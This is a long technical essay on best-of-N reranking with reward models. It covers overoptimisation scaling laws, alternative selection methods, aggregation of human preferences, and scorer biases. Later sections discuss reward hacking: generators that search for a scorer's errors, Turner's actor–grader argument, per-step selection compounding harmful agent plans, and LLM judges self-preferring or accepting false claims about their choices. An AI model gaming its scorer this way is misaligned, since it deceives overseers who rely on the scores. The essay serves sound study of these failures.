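For questions with a right answer, best-of-N succeeds when the best-scoring right answer outscores the best-scoring wrong one. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analysed when this happens. Moving from one draw to two improves accuracy exactly when a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. At large N, only the top ends of the two score distributions matter.

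If both distributions are normal, the wrong answers eventually win whenever their scores vary more, even if right answers score higher on average. The crossover comes at roughly

N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 3,000 candidates if the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, but at about 7 if it is 1.5. A modest change in the spread of wrong answers' scores can therefore determine whether best-of-64 helps or hurts.

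Yano and colleagues propose using the formula to stop sampling early. Their method fits two bell curves to the unlabelled scores, treats the curve with the higher mean as the scores of right answers, and estimates the crossover. It needs no answer key, but it would mislead on questions where the scorer gives wrong answers higher scores on average.

### The first scaling law

Measuring overoptimisation takes many judgments of true quality, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored those answers with the gold model.

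With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the generator, the gain in gold score from best-of-N followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where α sets the initial rise and β the rate at which overoptimisation eats into it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence. Since best-of-N's KL divergence grows only about as fast as log N, the decline is slow. If the peak came at N = 64, the gain wouldn't disappear until N was about 890,000.

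Gao and colleagues chose this formula after trying several on data up to N = 1,000, then found that it held at N up to 60,000, which is more convincing than if they had fitted it to all the data afterwards. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies reached higher gold scores. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

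Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Beyond that, more data helped, but the researchers found no clean formula for how much it helped.

### The 2026 revision

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. With M training comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

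√min(log M, K).

In the theoretical model, the number of comparisons, M, and the KL divergence from the generator, K, each limit the gain in true reward. True rewards are independent and normal, so M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers, and the best estimate for every other answer is the average. The best of 2M normal draws is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. No distribution within a KL divergence of K from the generator can gain more than √(2K) standard deviations. The smaller limit applies, so once K exceeds about log M, stronger selection doesn't help because the comparisons provide no further information.

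A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 requests. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters using 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new requests with 8,192 answers to each, tried values of N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score. They then fitted several curves to these peaks. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for three of the best-of-N experiments.

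| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

In the noisy versions, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. Logarithmic growth clearly fits the results better than growth in proportion to M or √M. √log M and log M fit almost equally well, although statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The curve fits even though the gold scores weren't normally distributed, which is a departure from the theory behind it.

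More data therefore raises the gain surprisingly little. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. The new law describes the best gain available when engineers stop at the right N. It doesn't replace Gao and colleagues' formula for what happens beyond that N.

### Is best-of-N suboptimal?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that even with the ideal N, best-of-N can do much worse than the best possible method. This doesn't conflict with the proof by Sriraman and Block, mentioned earlier, that a well-chosen N makes best-of-N optimal, because the two proofs start from different assumptions.

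| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | High average true reward | High win rate against the generator's own answers |
| What makes a scorer accurate | Small average squared error | Few pairs in the wrong order |
| Best-of-N at the ideal N | Can fall well short of the best method | Optimal, up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N at very large N | Overoptimises | Overoptimises |

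Huang and colleagues measure the scorer's error ε as the root of its average squared error over the generator's answers. A small average can hide large errors on rare answers. If ε is 0.05 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, the scorer could be perfect on 99% of answers and wrong by 0.5 on the rest. Best-of-100 would then draw at least one misjudged answer 63% of the time. The loss from such errors can grow as ε√N, while too small an N misses good answers. The best choice of N leaves a worst-case loss of order ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves order ε. If ε is 0.001, these losses are 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for the best possible method, ignoring constants.

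InferenceTimePessimism, the proposed alternative, uses the candidates' scores to calculate a floor, then accepts each answer with a probability proportional to how far its score is above that floor. It achieves the order-ε guarantee, which doesn't weaken as N grows. On school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while InferenceTimePessimism kept its accuracy gains.

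Sriraman and Block object that squared error is an odd measure for a method that ignores the size of the scores. They instead count how often the scorer and the true ranking disagree about which of two generated answers is better. Win rate also gives rare, excellent answers less weight than true reward does. If the top thousandth of answers have a true reward of 1.0 and the next thousandth 0.2, choosing from the second group instead of the first lowers the true reward by 0.8, but it lowers the win rate only from 99.95% to 99.85%. The proof that best-of-N is suboptimal depends on rare answers of this kind.

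The two measures agree when every answer is either right or wrong, and so do the papers. Huang and colleagues also found that best-of-N is close to optimal when the system they compare it with makes no answer more than a fixed number of times as likely as the generator does. In other cases, the choice between the measures depends on whether the size of a mistake matters, as it did in the earlier example of the dangerous medical error. Sriraman and Block themselves show that a scorer that misorders few pairs can still lose a lot of average reward.

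Neither proof gives the ideal N for a particular request. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a condition for it from the distribution of the winner's percentile rank. At N = 16, a slight increase in N moves probability from answers below about the 94th percentile of the scorer's ranking to answers above it. The increase helps only if the answers that gain probability are truly better, on average, than those that lose it. Checking this requires true ratings of top-scoring answers, and an ordinary test set contains few of those.

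### Choosing less sharply

Sriraman and Block's own remedy is to draw N answers and return a random one from the highest-scoring fraction. If that fraction is one sixteenth, no answer becomes more than about 16 times as likely as in a single draw, however large N is. In the example with rare large errors, overrated answers would be returned only about 1.6% of the time at N = 1,000, and average quality would be about 1.9 instead of 1.37. Someone still has to choose the fraction.

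Soft best-of-N gives every candidate a chance of being chosen that rises with its score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) makes the probability of choosing a candidate with score r proportional to exp(r/λ). As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-N, and as λ grows, it approaches a uniformly random choice. With λ = 1, the four pieces of car advice from the first example (scores 0.7, 1.1, 2.0 and −0.4) would be chosen 15%, 23%, 57% and 5% of the time. For a fixed λ, increasing N brings the output closer to the solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, instead of favouring ever higher scores.

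The system can now return different answers from the same candidate set, so the guarantee against reversals no longer holds. The odds between two candidates still depend only on their own scores, as Luce's axiom requires, and at λ = 1 they match the Bradley-Terry model's predictions. But the size of the gaps between scores now matters, so a scorer with a badly calibrated scale can make the system's choices worse in ways that ordinary best-of-N would avoid.

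The practical gains from soft selection can be small. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, where raising N increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. With 75 candidates in each of 60 cases, no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error.

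### Taking a vote among winners

If Best-of-N is run many times on the same question, the right answer is often the most common result, though any single run may be wrong. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) therefore draws thousands of small random subsets from the N scored solutions, takes the highest scorer in each, and returns the most common final answer among these winners. Resampling takes almost no compute because the solutions already have scores. The subsets have to be much smaller than N. In subsets of size N drawn with replacement, the single top-scoring solution would appear about 63% of the time and win whenever it appeared, so one large scoring error could still decide the vote.

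The method beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of generator, scorer and benchmark. These are the accuracies on a set of competition mathematics problems with 128 solutions each and the reward model ArmoRM:

| Generator | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Score-weighted vote | Majority of the bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 60.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.2% | 52.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
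| Qwen2.5 3B | 60.6% | 66.4% | 67.1% | 68.5% |

For Llama, most of the improvement comes from voting itself, since a plain majority vote that ignores the scorer already gains nine points. The method also makes the system more consistent whether or not it is right. If the most common winner is wrong, voting returns it nearly every time, whereas best-of-N would sometimes find the right answer by luck. The method works only when a program can tell that two solutions reach the same answer, which rules out essays and most advice.

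### Rejecting every candidate

In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) let the system decline to answer when every candidate is bad. In their training data, the person comparing answers can reject all of them. Ordinary comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in the scores for each request. The option to reject fixes that constant, so that a score above zero means "acceptable".

A threshold of zero isn't strict enough when N is large, because more draws give more chances for a bad answer to score above zero by mistake. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold with N, so that the best of N answers to a hard request passes no more often than a single answer would pass at zero. If 95% of single answers to hard requests score below zero, the threshold for N = 32 is the score that 99.84% of those answers fall below.

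The experiment used 1,000 film-review prompts, with a small model continuing each review and a sentiment classifier standing in for human judges. Raising N from 1 to 32 improved the average true reward but also increased the number of unacceptable answers that the scorer rated acceptable from 104 to 210. Drawing two batches of 16, with the stricter thresholds, cut that number to 63 and lowered the average reward only from 0.486 to 0.466. The test is narrow, since positive sentiment is much easier to score than good advice.

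A threshold can reject winners with marginal scores, but not an answer that the scorer overrates by 10 points, because that answer clears any threshold a good answer could meet. Random sampling finds such an answer only when the generator happens to write one, whereas a generator that searched for the scorer's errors could find them in far fewer attempts.

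## Whose preferences does the scorer express?

The idea of a true reward assumes that each answer has one true level of quality for the scorer to measure. When people disagree about which answer is better, the scorer still has to give each answer one score. The resulting ranking depends on the people who compared the training answers, the developer who chose and instructed them, the language model the scorer is built on, and the method that turns comparisons into scores. It may differ from the ranking that any of the people who compared the answers would give.

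### One score for three people

Suppose three people rank three pieces of advice about the old car.

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Repair | Sell | Lease |
| Ben | Sell | Lease | Repair |
| Cara | Lease | Repair | Sell |

Each person's preferences are consistent. But Ana and Cara prefer repairing to selling, Ana and Ben prefer selling to leasing, and Ben and Cara prefer leasing to repairing, so the majority preferences form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox again, with three people instead of three wordings.

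As with the single judge's cycle earlier, a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, because each wins half its comparisons overall. It therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although every pair splits two to one.

Small changes in the training data turn this tie into a ranking, even if nobody changes their mind. The next table gives the fitted scores, with zero as the midpoint.

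| Comparisons in the training data | Repair | Sell | Lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair against sell twice as often | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0 |
| A reworded copy of "sell" added | 0.17 | 0 | −0.17 |

The second row ranks repairing first, leasing second and selling last, an order that none of the three people holds. Doubling the comparisons between selling and leasing instead would have put selling first. The model can only represent transitive rankings, so it produces one even when the group's preferences aren't transitive. Best-of-N then picks the option with the highest score, however small the gaps between scores are.

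*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses the problem in the third row. The number of near-copies in the training data may depend more on the generator than on what people want. One remedy is to give less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

Under certain assumptions about preferences, majority cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves this by dividing the answers into small separate groups, each with at least a fixed chance of containing a cycle. If three people ranked 64 answers at random, the chance of at least one majority cycle would be 70% or more, but real raters agree with each other far more than random rankings would.

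### When does a score fit?

The exact condition comes from Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. For each pair of answers, take the log-odds, ln(P(A beats B)/P(B beats A)), which the Bradley-Terry model equates with the difference between their scores. Some set of scores reproduces all the log-odds if and only if they sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. (This assumes that chains of comparisons connect all the answers and that no preference is unanimous.)

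If scores exist, the sum around a cycle has to be zero because everything cancels:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

Conversely, if every cycle sums to zero, we can give one answer a score of zero and find the other scores by adding up log-odds along any chain of comparisons, since every chain gives the same total. For Ana, Ben and Cara, each of the three log-odds is ln 2, or about 0.69, so they sum to 2.08 and no scores fit.

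Preferences can fail this test even when the majorities are transitive. In an example from Xing, with rounded numbers, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. A beats both rivals, but the log-odds around the cycle sum to 2.0, and the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first. A might be the best answer but have an advantage over C that takes effort to notice, so hurried raters split almost evenly. Under the model, that split implies that A and C are close in quality, but choices alone can't show whether the difference is small or just hard to notice.

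Xing also looked for this kind of misfit in 15,001 human votes between pairs of 32 chatbots. The part of the log-odds that no scores could represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with 2.5% expected from random noise. The excess was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the evidence was weaker when ties counted as half-wins (p = 0.06). The votes also mix many people and requests, so we can't use them to measure how often raters' preferences fail the test on a single request.

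### The Borda count and hidden context

B comes first in that example because it wins 64% of its comparisons on average, while A wins 60%. A Borda count, which ranks answers by their wins, gives the same order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers this way, provided that the data include every pair equally often and the model can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which uses the fact that each answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed one at the best fit. A higher score means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the answers by their observed averages.

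Siththaranjan and colleagues use the result to study hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who is doing the rating. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. If reading about the grants leaves each of the 80% who are well off 1 unit worse off and each of the other 20% 10 units better off, the average user gains 1.2 units. But a response that includes the information loses 80% of its comparisons with one that doesn't, so the reward model ranks it lower.

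They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons like these. Bradley-Terry training still ranks the answers correctly if people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant advice breaks that condition because it divides people much more than ordinary advice does.

Their paper also shows that an answer's Borda count equals the average percentile rank the raters would give it. Best-of-N therefore discards strength of preference twice, first when training turns the raters' choices into scores, then again when selection uses only the order of those scores.

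Developers can change the voting rule, and many do so by replacing the individual votes on each pair with the majority verdict before training. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by their number of majority wins. It would put A first in Xing's example but still leave Ana, Ben and Cara with a three-way tie. In a real reward model, the same parameters also have to fit every comparison, which can break even basic guarantees. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer below another even when every rater preferred the first.

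### What the developer decides

Developers choose what raters should look for, and one score may have to combine several aims. In a widely used dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained scorers on each half and on both together, then tested the scorers on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

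| Training comparisons | Harmful answer outscores safe one | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The scorer in the last row predicts a range of possible scores for each answer and uses a value near the bottom of that range. An answer that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, so this value is low. Each answer still gets one fixed number, so the choices are still guaranteed to be consistent.

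The developer also decides whose feedback counts. In an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. It later concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Anthropic has Claude rank possible responses with the help of a constitution, which Anthropic wrote to describe how Claude should behave, and can train later models on those rankings. The rankings therefore depend partly on the developer's own text.

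Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores of seven reward models with answers to US opinion surveys from 60 demographic groups. How closely the scores matched people's answers overall depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models (average rank correlation of 0.67). The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Elle found no evidence that prompts could steer the models away from their social biases. These results don't show that anyone set out to represent those groups, because a model can match a group's survey answers by accident.

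### How firm are the preferences?

All this assumes that raters have stable preferences to report. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with 50 people recruited online, who compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised the rejected answer in detail.

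The page didn't show the two answers side by side, so this was partly a test of memory. A rater can choose for good reasons and forget the choice a minute later. But the participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many of the original choices weren't firm.

Wu then told fifteen LLM judges, matter-of-factly, that they had chosen the other answer. Nine of them accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When only the choice remained, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though several judges still almost never accepted the claim. When Wu instead reported the choice correctly and explicitly pressed the judges to change it, the median success rate was 91.4%. Reranking doesn't normally involve pressuring the judge, so this last result matters less here than the evidence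 that some judges have no firm preference once their reasoning is removed.

Wu tested how unreliable labels affect a scorer by reversing a random share of the labels in a set of human comparisons and training reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most quality checks to catch. Reversing 50% made the labels pure noise, and best-of-64 with the resulting scorer did no better than a random pick, as judged by a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. The noise-trained scorer's own top scores still rose with N, as any scorer's would, and it tended to score longer answers higher. Its ranking was still transitive, as any ranking by score is, but it reflected none of the raters' preferences.

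Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs that were closest in quality did much more damage than reversing the 30% that were furthest apart. This seems to conflict with Brocai and Becker's argument that errors on close pairs are mostly harmless. The difference may be that Wu reversed *every* close pair, which consistently trains a model towards the wrong preference, while a judge's occasional errors partly cancel out.

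### What the base model contributes

Laboratories usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and some of that model's tendencies remain after training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They extended the earlier one-word test to 54 prompts about the greatest or worst thing ever, and used a word list developed by psychologists to compare words about individual achievement, such as "success", with words about relationships, such as "love".

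The Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. Among the ten highest-scoring words for each Gemma-based model, an average of five were about relationships and none about achievement. For the Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were about relationships and 2.3 about achievement. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, as it should if the models differ in what they favour.

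Differences in developers and training data could have explained the difference among these ten models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical settings and the same roughly 77,000 human preferences. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Before any reward training, the two language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, which suggests that it comes from pretraining.

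More training data narrowed the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models, which mostly disappeared with about 100,000 comparisons from another dataset. But reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. A large gap also remained between two models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

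Two laboratories that use the same generator and the same raters could therefore still get different answers if they built their scorers from different models. The experiments don't show how often that happens with full-length answers. An inherited preference for "freedom" over "love" should matter more in advice about leaving a job than in a solution to an equation.

### When the scorer and generator are related

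A laboratory may build its scorer and its generator from the same base model. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured whether judges favour answers from their own model family. Four families each answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in all, and no judge rated answers it had written itself.

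To measure a judge's bias toward its own model family, Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. The rate at which a judge prefers its own family's answers to everyone else's is a poor measure alone, because it mostly reflects which family writes better answers. By that measure, Qwen, whose answers were the strongest, looked heavily biased, and Yi, whose answers were the weakest, looked almost unbiased.

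| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Rounding accounts for the small discrepancy in the last row. The preference remained after controlling for answer length, estimated quality and, on a subset, the verdicts of human raters. It may be larger than these figures suggest, because judges reversed their verdict when the order of the answers was swapped on 55.4% of pairs, and those pairs counted as ties.

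Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token for token, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish a cause.

In ordinary best-of-N, one generator writes every candidate, so a scorer's preference for its own model family would raise all the scores equally and leave the choice unchanged. With several generators, that preference could shift the choice towards candidates from the scorer's family. Even with one generator, though, some candidates are more predictable than others. If a scorer built from the same base model favours text it finds predictable, it will tend to favour the generator's most typical answers, giving the generator further influence on the result through the score. None of these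 experiments tested this directly.

A scorer related to the generator is also worse at catching its mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine kinds of problem and measured how much accuracy improved when the system kept only the solutions a verifier accepted. The improvement was greatest when the generator and verifier came from different model families, and it shrank as their solutions became more alike. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from their own family. Shared blind spots are one explanation. Another is that some newer models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer mistakes for a second check to find.

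*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates shared errors from general leniency. Six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written each one. A model was more likely to accept a wrong answer it had written itself, even after allowing for how lenient each model was as a verifier and how convincing each model's errors were.

Using a scorer unrelated to the generator may reduce best-of-N performance only slightly. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models built from a different base than the generator, or trained on different kinds of prompts, performed well in best-of-N but did worse in reinforcement learning.

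### The same observations, different weights

Scorers can also disagree because they weigh the same qualities differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time about which answer had more of a given attribute. In one comparison, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans, although all of them found the same plan more specific.

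That average leaves out verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, and agreement was below the average on some of the attributes that matter most. When judges chose different winners, they agreed only 64.2% of the time about which answer was more factually accurate.

Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each attribute had in each judge's overall choices. The weights differed considerably between judges, but each judge's weights were stable across different halves of the data. For Gemma-3-27B, for instance, empathy had more weight than correctness. Replacing a judge's weights with ones fitted to a dataset's reference labels raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%, without changing the judge itself.

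This makes a scorer's priorities visible and adjustable, but a developer still has to choose which labels to fit, and longer answers tend to win in one of the datasets and lose in another. The method also compares answers in pairs on each attribute, so three equally weighted attributes could reproduce the cycle between Ana, Ben and Cara inside a single judge. Scoring each answer separately on each attribute and then adding the scores would prevent that.

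## Does the system pursue the scorer's goal as an agent would?

Whether the system pursues the scorer's goal as an agent would depends mainly on the generator. A generator that merely samples will sometimes, by chance, write an answer that the scorer overrates, and selection can make such answers more common only by a limited factor. A generator that aims at a high score can look for answers that the scorer overrates, so the limit on selection then gives little protection.

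### The N-fold limit

Write p(y) for the chance that a single draw from the generator produces answer y. The system can return y only if at least one of its N draws produced it. Each draw does so with probability p(y), and the chance that at least one does is no larger than the sum of those N probabilities. So

P(system returns y) ≤ N × p(y).

Now let h(y) be the harm that answer y does, counted as zero or more. Multiplying both sides by h(y) and adding up over all answers gives

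expected harm with selection ≤ N × expected harm from a single draw.

The proof does not use the scores, so it holds for a judge with circular preferences and even for a scorer that an attacker designed. The exact formula from Sessa and colleagues, given earlier, implies the same limit.

Suppose each response from the generator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of advising a car owner to tape over the brake warning light and keep driving. Best-of-64 can return that advice at most 0.64% of the time, however highly the scorer rates it. At N = 10,000 the limit reaches 100%, and the system would return the advice about 63% of the time if the scorer ranked it first.

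No part of such a system has to know about the scorer's weakness. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate probability on a scorer's mistakes.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, designed an agent with a similar limit, called a quantilizer. It ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. A maximiser might cause a crash if that paid best. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of ordinary trading strategies does at most 10 times the expected harm of picking at random from all of them. If it draws from the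 top 1%, the limit rises to 100 times.

A quantilizer that draws from the top sixteenth has the same cap as best-of-16 but spreads the extra probability differently. The figures in the table are for the case where answers never repeat.

| | Best-of-16 | Random draw from the top sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible increase in an answer's probability | 16 times | 16 times |
| Average percentile rank of the result | 94.1% | 96.9% |
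| KL divergence from the generator | 1.84 | 2.77 |

The quantilizer gets a higher average rank for the same worst case because it makes every answer in the top sixteenth 16 times as likely. Best-of-16 does that only for the very best answers, and its overall distribution stays closer to the generator's. Sriraman and Block proposed returning a random candidate from the highest-scoring fraction as a remedy for overoptimisation, which is close to using a quantilizer.

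*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that the quantilizer is the best choice under certain conditions. If the designer knows only the average hidden harm of the base distribution, no strategy with the same cap can guarantee a better result. This holds only if the hidden effects are all harms. Suppose half of a generator's answers have a side effect worth +10 and half have one worth −10, for an average of zero. If the scorer rates the harmful half higher, best-of-16 will return a harmful answer nearly every time, for an average close to −10. Average harm, counted without the benefits, only doubles from 5 to 10, which is well within the limit. The limit doesn't cover harm minus benefit, because selection can remove the benefits altogether.

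Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple video games in which the score the system saw differed from what the designer wanted. In the pinball game, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Reinforcement learning exploited the score in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers by the designer's measure. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one game. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

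MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, and best-of-N has the same weakness when an AI agent uses it at every step of a task. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten particular steps in a row, and the generator proposes each one a quarter of the time. On its own, the generator would complete the plan about once in a million attempts. If the system instead chooses among four candidates at every step, and the scorer always scores the harmful one highest, it takes each harmful step 68% of the time and completes the plan about 2% of the time, roughly 23,000 times as often. Choosing once among four complete ten-step attempts would at most quadruple the generator's chance of completing the plan.

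### When the generator aims at the score

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against designs in which an actor proposes plans to get the highest possible rating from a grader. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. An actor that aims for high estimates gains as much from a plan that misleads the grader as from one that makes diamonds, so it will look for misleading plans if they score higher.

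Turner compares a child who wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work with a child who wants to work hard. As they grow cleverer, only the first has a reason to learn what fools his mother. Turner thinks a better grader doesn't remove the problem. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an actor as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter than the actor.

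The argument doesn't apply to everything that uses a grader. Training a model with rewards doesn't by itself make the model aim at rewards. Turner also doesn't object to a person who thinks of a few plans, rates them and picks the best, since that person isn't trying to find whichever plan would get the highest rating. Best-of-N with a sampling generator works in much the same way. But Turner also objects to searching through every possible plan, since the search will find the misleading ones whether or not anyone wants them. Best-of-N gets closer to this as N grows, though it can find only what the generator can write.

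Critics replied that instilled values face the same difficulty. A mother who tries to make her son value hard work might instead teach him to value *difficult* work, so that he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Someone who trains a system to value diamonds might accidentally reward it for making pictures of diamonds. Either way, the designer has to convey what is good, and a capable system will pursue whatever the designer actually conveyed. A grader also only has to be good enough that this particular actor can't exploit its errors. Another advantage of a grader is that people can change their minds about what is good after the actor has been trained.

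Turner answered that the two kinds of error have different consequences. People with imperfect values still love their mothers, whereas a grader that badly overrates one plan among an enormous number can lead to disaster if the actor is looking for that plan. Turner had also claimed that an actor and a grader work against each other, so a sensible agent would avoid such a design. That claim held up less well, because someone who only wants to believe that he owns diamonds has an odd goal but not a contradictory one, and a commenter who had defended the claim conceded that it went too far.

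For reranking, I think the critics are right that designers can fail either way, but Turner is right that it matters whether the generator is looking for the scorer's errors. The earlier scorer badly overrates one answer in 1,000, so a generator that only samples rarely supplies such an answer at N = 16. A generator that knew about the flaw and aimed at the score could write one every time, even at N = 1. The N-fold limit would still hold, but it only limits the increase over that generator's own rate of bad answers, which would already be high.

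One of the critics likewise argued that considering only two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because whether it's safe depends on how those plans came about.

### Moving the ranking into the generator

A generator trained only on ordinary text and human demonstrations fits the sampling case, because the scorer played no part in its training. However, laboratories also use scorers to train many generators.

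The simplest way to train the scorer's ranking into the generator is to run best-of-N on many requests and fine-tune the generator on the winning answers. Sessa and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example. If the training works perfectly, a single draw from the new generator has the same distribution as best-of-N from the old one. The system no longer needs the scorer at answer time, because the scorer's ranking, including its mistakes, now affects what the generator writes.

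In the car example, 5% of the original generator's answers recommended repairing the car if the bill is low enough. Fine-tuning the generator perfectly on best-of-4 winners would raise that to 19%. Running best-of-4 on the new generator would then give 56%, the same as best-of-16 on the original. Four draws from the original could never have given more than 20%. The limit still applies to each round, but it is relative to the latest generator rather than the original.

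Sessa and colleagues built their training method, BOND, around this compounding. It trains the model partly to copy winning answers and partly by rewarding the model's own answers for ranking high. In the practical version, the model learns to imitate the best of two answers from a slightly older copy of itself, which is gradually updated. If each round worked perfectly, it would double N, so 20 rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,048,576. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance under the original generator would then appear about 65% of the time if the scorer ranked it first. In their summarisation experiment, training towards a fixed N of 4, 8 or 16 eventually stopped raising the score, while repeated rounds kept raising it and moving the model further from the original. Google used the method for Gemma 1.1 and several other open models.

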